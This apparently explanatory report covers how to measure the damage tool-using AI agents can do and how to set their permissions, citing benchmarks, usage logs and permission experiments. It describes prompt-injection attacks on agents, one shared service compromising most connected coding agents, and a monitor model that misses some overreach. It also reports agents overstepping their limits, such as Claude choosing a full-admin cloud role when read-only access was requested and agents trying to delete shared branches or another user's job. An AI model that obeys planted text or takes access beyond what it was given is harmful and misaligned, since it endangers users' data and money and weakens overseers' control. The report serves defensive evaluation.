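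DamageFlow has working sandboxes for email, documents, code repositories and a registry of MCP-style tools, and specifications for adding calendars, customer databases and file systems. Its tests cover instructions planted in content the agent reads, instructions hidden in a tool's description, tools that interfere with trusted ones, and attacks that pass from one agent to another. A fixed program compares the states and scores only the actual effects, ignoring the agent's explanation.

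The Blast Radius Score divides each unauthorised effect into four parts, illustrated here with the support agent:

| Part | A mild case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Resource sensitivity | A delivery note | A customer's home address |
| Action impact | A wrong edit | A deletion |
| Propagation | The effect stays in one record | The agent plants an instruction that later sessions read |
| Recovery cost | Ten minutes to restore an old version | Two hours to rebuild a record by hand |

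Measuring the parts of damage separately is useful because they can vary independently. *AURA-Eval* (2026) rates agents' actions on six dimensions. In one of its examples, permanently deleting unimportant cache files rates high on irreversibility and low on sensitivity. AURA-Eval also rates how many people or records an action directly touches, and whether anyone could have stopped it before it took effect.

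In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents with the same 20 percent attack-success rate differed 89-fold in Blast Radius Score. The size of that gap depends on the score's formula and weights, which the paper's abstract doesn't give. Suppose a score has four parts, each rated from 1 to 5, and one effect is rated 1 on every part while another is rated 5. Adding the ratings gives totals of 4 and 20, a five-fold gap, while multiplying them gives 1 and 625. An 89-fold gap therefore doesn't mean that one agent did 89 times as much damage.

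*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses a narrower score with a published formula, for agents that repair online services:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a)

The score for a proposed repair a is the sum of w(s) × p(s|a) over the services that depend on the one under repair. The weight w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of a simulation during which the service is noticeably slower or fails more often. A repair that disrupts a service of weight 1 for half the simulation and another of weight 0.4 throughout scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Readers can recompute the score and dispute the weights. But it covers only service disruptions, so the support agent could delete a customer's record and score zero.

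### What a small pilot can show

DamageFlow's pilot compared one pair of agents and shows that agents with equal success rates can do very different amounts of damage. One pair can't show how common such gaps are, and the factor of 89 may be unstable.

A rate of 20 percent means 16 successful attacks in 80 scenarios, or fewer if some scenarios contained no attack. Suppose both agents failed 16 times and each of the first agent's failures scored 1. The second agent's total score would be 89 times as high if each of its failures scored 89, or if 15 scored 1 and one scored 1,409. In the second case, a different decision in one scenario would give the agents nearly equal scores. A reader needs the full list of outcomes to tell these cases apart.

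The success rate is uncertain too. If 16 of 80 attacks succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 30 percent. An outcome that never occurs in 80 runs could still have a true rate of up to 3.7 percent. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calculates that a test needs 62 attack scenarios for each defence to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60 to 35 percent. Comparing the rates of rare disasters takes far more scenarios.

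*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reports the same kind of gap on different data, using a published severity scale. The scale's seven levels run from no harm through blocked attempts, reversible changes, irreversible changes, effects on other people and gains in access, to chains of actions that get worse at each step. In one test, removing dangerous tools cut the attack-success rate against GPT-4o mini from 40 percent to zero. But the benchmark counted only emails to the attacker, and in one run the agent instead invited the attacker's address to a calendar event, which was caught using the severity scale.

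In another test, a defence that marks outside text as untrusted lowered the success rate from 48 to 40 percent, but the number of runs at the two worst levels rose from one to three. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The calendar invitation is stronger evidence, because one case is enough to show that a success check has missed a route.

### Counting the agents one attacker reaches

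A simpler measure counts compromised agents. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, connected ten coding agents, each working for a different developer, to one service under a malicious developer's control. If C agents carry out the attacker's action, the blast radius is C/10. They repeated the test 15 times for each model:

| Model | Mean agents compromised, out of ten | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
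| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.47 | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.80 | 98.0% |
| Codestral-2508 | 9.87 | 98.7% |

The measure uses no weights, and anyone can check the arithmetic. It shows that one faulty shared service can affect nearly everyone who depends on it, which an assessment of any single agent would miss.

However, it counts every compromised agent equally, whether the agent gave away a network address or a login credential. It also adds little information beyond the ordinary success rate. When Fu and colleagues tried the same ten attacks on one agent at a time, the average success rates were 84.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 98.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same as the blast radius. This is expected because the ten agents worked independently. The number of victims depends mainly on how many agents use the service. Fu and colleagues used a small to-do application and don't claim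 that the rates would be the same in production.

### Errors in the scoring program

A sandbox test is only as accurate as the program that decides what counts as damage. Shaw audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted, without checking how. Ordinary tasks often needed the same tools. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs using the arguments of each call, the attack success rate fell from 21.7 to 1.2 percent. Under the original rule, the support agent would fail almost every time it answered a customer, because a thief would also want it to send an email.

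The benchmark's second fault was that in 39 of its 43 attack scenarios, the planted text never reached the agent, but each still counted as an attack. A model with a reported success rate of 62.8 percent scored zero after Shaw corrected the faults. Such errors are hard to spot because the wrong numbers look plausible, and this benchmark kept no record of individual calls.

*ROPE* (2026) proposes testing whether a scoring program requires, for each success it records, a change that only the attack could have produced. One existing check searched the agent's attempted calls for the right sequence and ignored the final state, so it would report a successful attack even if a defence had blocked every call.

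Attempts are still worth recording, as long as the assessor reports them separately from effects. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) gives a reason why neither can replace the other. Suppose the support agent issues a refund and the connection drops before the payment system replies. The agent sees the same error whether or not the refund went through, so it can't tell which happened until it checks the status. If it retries without checking, the customer receives the correct amount if the first refund failed and double if it succeeded. A test that includes only the case where the first refund failed would record no damage, even though retrying without checking could be expensive. The paper's scorer checks the whole payment ledger against the task and ignores the agent's final answer.

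### Evidence from real use

Sandbox scenarios contain only what their designers thought of, so assessors also need evidence from working agents, such as incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents harmed people's files. Agents overwrote or otherwise wrote to files in 44 percent, deleted files in 39 percent, and leaked secrets in 17 percent. In 42 percent, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, which suggests that the project folder is a poor estimate of a coding agent's blast radius. Incident reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong and people seldom report small losses.

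Logs include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Stein's download data show which tools people install, while a model provider can see which tools agents call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the public interface through which other companies use Anthropic's models. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the calls, so Claude classified them.

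Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (an error would have no consequences) to 10 (an error could cause substantial harm). It also rated autonomy from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it describes the scores as comparative indicators.

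80 percent of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures come with several caveats, most of which Anthropic states itself:

- The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there.
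- Claude judged each call from its immediate context, which may not show whether a company keeps backups. A deletion that looks reversible may not be, and the reverse is also possible.
- The data consist of separate calls, so they can't show harm that takes several steps, such as looking up a record and then emailing it.
- Some calls came from tests, including many of the riskiest ones.
- Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Coding agents make many small file edits, so they weigh more heavily in the sample than agents that finish a job in three calls.
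- Anthropic left out groups with too few calls or customers, which could include unusual and dangerous uses.

The data also come from a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It examines how people direct Claude Code rather than how other companies' agents use tools, so it doesn't update the 0.8 percent figure.

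### Why a small share can still matter

At 0.8 percent, a million tool calls include about 8,000 irreversible actions. If one in a thousand of those were a serious mistake, there would be eight permanent mistakes per million calls, or 800 a day for a provider handling a hundred million calls daily. The error rate and call volume are invented, but they show that the percentage alone isn't enough to judge whether the damage is tolerable.

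A reader also cannot combine the figures to find how many irreversible actions had no human involvement. If people were involved in irreversible actions as often as in others, about 2,200 of the 8,000 would have had no human involvement. But the true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000, because the 27 percent of calls without a person could include all of the irreversible actions or none of them. Anthropic found less human involvement in complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than in the simplest ones (87 percent), which is a reason not to assume that supervision is evenly spread.

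An average across all agents is also a poor guide to any one of them. One of the three calls the support agent makes to answer a parcel question is irreversible, a share about forty times the average.

Past use doesn't limit future use either, and habits can change within months. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. A log from a period of close supervision may therefore be a poor guide to what agents do when people stop checking.

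Attackers make an agent's past performance an even less reliable guide to future damage. If the support agent has answered 100,000 tickets without leaking a record, the leak rate for tickets of that kind is probably below 3 in 100,000. But an attacker can write a ticket unlike any of them and, if it causes a leak, send it again.

### A test for the support agent

The shop can combine these methods in a test of its own. The procedure has seven steps.

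1. Build a copy of the shop's systems with invented customers. Include the warehouse software, the refund limits and an outbox that records emails without sending them.
2. Write the scenarios. Some should be attacks, but most should be ordinary requests. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, point out that agents can expose sensitive information even when nobody is attacking them. Include tickets that are easy to mishandle, such as one from a customer who shares a name with another, and dropped connections both before and after a payment goes through.
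3. For each scenario, list the permitted changes, emails and lookups. Anything else counts as damage.
4. Test the scoring program. Carry out each attack by hand and confirm that the program reports it, then complete the ordinary task correctly and confirm that it reports nothing. Check in the log that planted text reached the agent.
5. Run every scenario at least 20 times, each time from a fresh copy.
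6. Record unauthorised effects, blocked attempts and disclosures separately. Use the shop's own repair costs where it has them, and count leaked records without giving them a price.
7. Report every type of outcome and the worst single run, as well as the average. Repeat the test when the model, a tool or a limit changes.

Tests should be repeated because an agent may handle the same task differently each time. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts but completed only 47.5 percent of the tasks on all 20 attempts. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4 percent of tasks at least once and only 10.9 percent every time, so its results were inconsistent on more than three quarters of them. These figures measure task completion, and a failed task may do no damage, but harmful actions could vary between runs in the same way. A mistake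 that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs.

Suppose the shop runs 40 scenarios 20 times each, with the $2,000 daily refund cap in place:

| Outcome | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised effect | 769 | $0 | $0 |
| Wrong address edited, restored in time | 24 | $5 | $120 |
| One unjustified refund of $200 | 5 | $200 | $1,000 |
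| Repeated refunds until the cap stopped them | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| One customer's record emailed to a stranger | 1 | Not priced | 1 record leaked |

The agent did damage in 31 of 800 runs, or 3.9 percent, and the average cost was $3.90 per run. Another version might also fail 31 times, but only by editing wrong addresses, at a total cost of $155. The two versions would have the same failure rate, but the first costs 20 times as much and leaks a record. A single run accounts for almost two thirds of the first version's cost. Without that run, it would cost about 7 times as much as the second, so the shop should repeat that scenario many more times before relying on the comparison.

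The test can't rule out the worst outcomes. The agent never deleted the wrong customer in 800 runs, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.37 percent, or nearly four wrong deletions a day at 1,000 tickets a day. This bound also assumes that the runs resemble 800 different tickets, when they are 40 tickets repeated. If only an unusual kind of ticket triggers a deletion, 40 is the more relevant sample size, and as many as 7 percent of tickets could be of that kind. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million varied runs.

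For these outcomes, the shop should cause the mistake deliberately instead of waiting for the model to make it. A tester can replace the model with a short script that uses the agent's credentials to make the harmful calls directly, such as deleting a hundred customers, requesting an eleventh $200 refund or emailing the warehouse. This shows what the systems allow, and the shop can measure how long it takes to notice and repair the damage. The test might reveal, for example, that nobody notices the deleted customers until the next morning, which three million runs without a mistake would not have shown.

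## Using the measurements to set permissions

The measurements come in different units, such as tools, customer records, dollars and minutes. Combining them into one number would hide differences that matter when a company decides what to allow. A profile lists each measurement in its own row, with a note on how far to trust it.

### A profile of the support agent

Suppose the shop makes three changes to the support agent:

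- send_email can write only to the address that opened the ticket.
- archive_customer replaces delete_customer. It hides a record until an employee restores it.
- The payment system refuses refunds after the first $2,000 in any 24 hours, and the agent can't change that setting.

The loss rows below assume ten calls a minute to each tool and an hour until somebody stops the agent.

| Measure | Before | After | Confidence in the "after" entry |
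|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 6 tools, 5 scopes | 6 tools, 5 scopes | High, from a running session |
| Gravest irreversible action | Emailing any customer's record to a stranger, then deleting it | Emailing any customer's record to a stranger | High, because one test call shows it |
| Dangerous combinations | Lethal trifecta, Rule of Two broken, stored text that later sessions read | The same | High, for the same reason |
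| Reachable systems | Ticket queue, customer database, refund account, any email address, the warehouse through its inbox | Ticket queue, customer database, refund account, the address that opened the ticket | Medium, because it covers only known routes |
| Loss with a price | $243,000 | $8,000 | High for refunds once a test confirms the cap, low for the rest |
| Loss without a price | 600 records leaked, 600 shipments | 600 records leaked | Low, because the rate and the hour are guesses |

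The $243,000 consists of $120,000 in refunds, $120,000 in deleted records and $3,000 to reverse 600 wrong edits at $5 each. After the changes, the agent can pay out $2,000, and employees would spend $3,000 restoring archived records and $3,000 reversing edits. The cap and the archive each account for about half of the reduction. The email limit removes the warehouse from the systems the agent can reach but doesn't stop the theft of records.

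None of the changes affects the inventory or the dangerous combinations. The weighted total from earlier would fall only from 20 to 18, entirely because of the archive. The unchanged rows suggest that the shop should next limit get_customer and update_customer to the customer who opened the ticket.

The "after" column also depends on details that the shop should test. The credential's "write customers" scope may still allow deletion, though no tool offers it. The agent could blank out a record with update_customer, and the loss would be permanent if nobody noticed within 30 days. If the ticket system trusts the sender line of an email, a stranger could open a ticket that appears to come from the warehouse inbox, and the agent's reply would trigger a shipment.

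### Approving, limiting or refusing a tool

To decide on a new tool, the assessor can fill in the profile again as if the agent already had it.

1. If a narrower tool does the same job, refuse the new one.
2. If no row gets worse, approve it.
3. If a row gets worse, look for a limit that another system can enforce, such as a fixed list of recipients, a cap or a credential that expires. Test the limit and fill in the row again. Approve the tool with that limit if the owner accepts the result.
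4. If the tool can do something irreversible that no limit makes tolerable, require a person's approval for each call.
5. If there would be too many requests for anyone to read, or nobody can say what the tool reaches, refuse it and leave the work to an employee.

Suppose managers want the reporting agent to email them a weekly summary. A tool that can write to any address would let an agent with private data send that data out, so the shop should limit the tool to a list of managers' addresses. A tool that let the support agent export the whole customer database could leak 10,000 records in one call, and an employee can run the occasional export instead. The coding agent's shell has no narrower substitute, so the shop has to limit what the shell can reach by removing stored credentials and restricting network access.

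The fourth rule follows a point in Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for "elastic" least privilege. A time limit restricts how long an agent holds a permission, but the agent can disclose data in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore advise either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use. The approver also needs to see what the call would do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools support a trial run, a preview, confirmation and rollback.

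Many companies put off restricting what their agents can do. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey in which 1,100 IT and security decision-makers each named their two main controls for AI. A quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says this is because nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, and the plan to restrict it later is rarely carried out. He suggests starting with the agent that can reach data the company must not lose, listing the three or four things it needs to do, and limiting it to those.

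### When to measure again

| Event | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or wider arguments for an old one | The whole profile |
| A wider credential | Inventory, reachable systems and losses, even if the tool list is the same |
| A new model | Sandbox tests, and any loss estimate that assumes a speed |
| A new connected agent | Combinations, reachable systems and the time needed to stop everything |

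An agent can cause the second event itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automatic check blocked it.

A new connected agent matters because agents can act on text that others write. *Airlock* (2026) describes a smart home where a bad schedule entry reaches an assistant's memory and leads to unwanted lamp commands. The lamp commands began seconds after the alert, while the slowest 1 percent of control commands to the busiest site took at least about 2.3 seconds. A shop that stops only the agent that made the mistake may therefore be too late to prevent its effects.

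Regular reviews can catch gradual changes. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that if an agent has requested the same extra permission in most of its recent tasks, its owner should consider making it permanent. They add that frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, not that it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time.

### What narrower permissions cost and gain

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares permissions set by department with permissions chosen for each task. Its dataset contains 600 requests to an invented company with six departments. Each request is labelled with the fewest permissions it needs, out of 15 available. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to risk, and an agent with all 15 scores 31. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests to predict the necessary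 permissions, then tested it on the other 100.

| Permissions the agent receives | Average weighted score | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31.00 | 0% |
| Those its department may use | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Those the model predicts, within the department's limits | 4.85 | 84.4% |

However, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed, which leaves an agent to ask for more access or fail. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that are correct, averaged over the permission types) of at least 0.90. Neither the trained model nor Claude Haiku 4.5 met both conditions at any of six settings.

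Noyan also tested fixed bans on dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. Noyan assumed that an attacker had bypassed the model, leaving each agent with its department's full set of permissions. The bans removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6 percent of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22 percent in security and 31 percent in data analysis. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the banned pair, but the system had removed it because the department held both. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent has already used the first, but hasn't tested this.

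These results come from invented, legitimate requests, and the model was tested on the same departments it was trained on. Because the model reads the text of each request, an attacker who can alter that text may be able to gain extra permissions.

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* describes BlastGuard, the defence that accompanies the DamageFlow benchmark. BlastGuard works out the minimum permissions from the user's request, tracks where untrusted text goes, and checks each call that would change something, including with a trial run. It also issues narrow temporary credentials and keeps a log for undoing changes. In the 80-scenario pilot, it reduced unauthorised damage while retaining 87.5 percent of "benign task utility". The abstract gives no figure for the reduction, so readers can't compare it with the lost utility.

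If that percentage means completed tasks, one harmless task in eight failed. At 1,000 tickets a day, the shop would have to handle 125 by hand, which would cost $625 a day if each took an employee ten minutes. The pilot is too small for a precise estimate. Even if all 80 scenarios were harmless tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the completion rate would run from about 78 to 93 percent.

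### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

A cheaper option is to leave the permissions alone and tell the agent how much power each tool has. Parkinson and colleagues tested this in their rerun of ToolPrivBench, described earlier, in which three narrow tools and three more powerful ones can all do the job. They added a label to each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In other runs, they added an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error, or both the labels and the instruction. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

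| Share of 544 scenarios | Nothing added | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| Used a powerful tool at any point | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Finished without a powerful tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Finished by any means | 96.0% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% |

The labels halved the first figure but hardly changed the second and third. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels, it switched to a powerful tool after one error. With labels, it tried each of the three narrow tools once before switching. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, and the call succeeded.

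The labels and instruction together raised the share of scenarios finished without a powerful tool on seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often called tools that didn't exist. Labels alone cut its completion rate from 82.0 to 45.2 percent. Labels alone also made DeepSeek-v3.2 more likely to use a powerful tool at some point, raising the rate from 62.9 to 71.3 percent. Even in their best condition, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of scenarios without a powerful tool.

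As a control, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with typical response times, which are unrelated to power. DeepSeek-v3.2 then used a powerful tool too early in 30.7 percent of scenarios, up from 18.6. A developer should therefore repeat behaviour tests after editing a tool's description, even if the tool works as before. In a smaller test on two models, the labels kept most of their benefit when the researchers replaced 30 percent of them with random numbers. This suggests labels needn't be exact. But a model may also follow a false label, so labels should come from a source attackers can't edit.

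The proposal for elastic least privilege would enforce the costs as well as display them. An agent starts with a few permissions and rents others for a limited time from a budget that refills. The cost per minute is:

cost rate = total weight of the rented permissions ÷ (1 − φ)

Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The price per minute is the total weight of the rented permissions divided by 1 − φ, where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already assembled. For an agent that has read public issues, which are untrusted text, φ is 1/3, so renting read access to the code costs 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access to a public repository brings φ to 2/3, and the two permissions together cost 4 ÷ (1/3) = 12 units a minute. The system never grants the last part of the combination, and it adds a surcharge to repeated requests.

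In a simulated repair of a failed build, an agent rented write access only when it needed it, held it for 6 minutes and spent 93 units. Renting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The team chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and does not present the simulation as evidence. The label experiment showed agents the costs but gave them no budget, so it doesn't show how agents would behave with both.

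### Misread tasks and habitual approval

Any system that sets permissions for each task has to interpret what the user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) and tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

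Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to check risky tool calls. The second model blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

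People who approve each call make different mistakes. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission requests, up from the 93 percent Anthropic had reported in March. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the 1,053 testers in the study described earlier refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, so the shop might get more careful reviews by asking less often and about larger decisions. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

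*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of incident reports described earlier, concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to files. A reviewer who reads every command may still approve a harmful one, so a preview of a command's effects helps more than its text.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for improving it. If the shop's managers asked developers to reduce the number of tools, a developer could merge the support agent's six tools into one, with an argument that selects the action. The tool count would fall from 6 to 1, the share of tools left unused on a typical task from 50 percent to zero, and the weighted total from 20 to 5. The agent could still do everything it could do before.

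Merging the tools would also make the agent harder to control. An application that asks for approval per tool would have to ask before every action, even a ticket lookup, or never ask. Its allow list could no longer block refunds while allowing emails. The profile's rows for irreversible actions, combinations, reachable systems and losses would stay the same, so the shop should base its limits on those rows and use the counts only to notice changes.

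Measures from the experiments have similar weaknesses. Noyan measures the share of permissions removed, which also rises when the system removes one that a task needs. Adding the department limits to the model's predictions raised the share from 84.2 to 84.4 percent, but both extra removals were mistakes. Noyan therefore says that readers should also look at the share of tasks left without a necessary permission.

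A company that tries to reduce approval requests can end up giving agents more access. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same access. It isn't clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules and keeps narrower ones.

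Developers can also distort a profile. If the shop splits the support agent into two agents, each with its own $2,000 daily refund cap, each profile still shows a $2,000 limit, but the shop can lose $4,000 a day. The cap should therefore apply to the combined refunds of all agents that use the refund account. Developers also have an incentive not to look hard for systems an agent can reach, because finding one, such as the warehouse inbox, makes the agent look worse. The shop can reduce this incentive by having someone else search for routes and by recording, next to the list of reachable systems, which routes that person tried and how long they spent.
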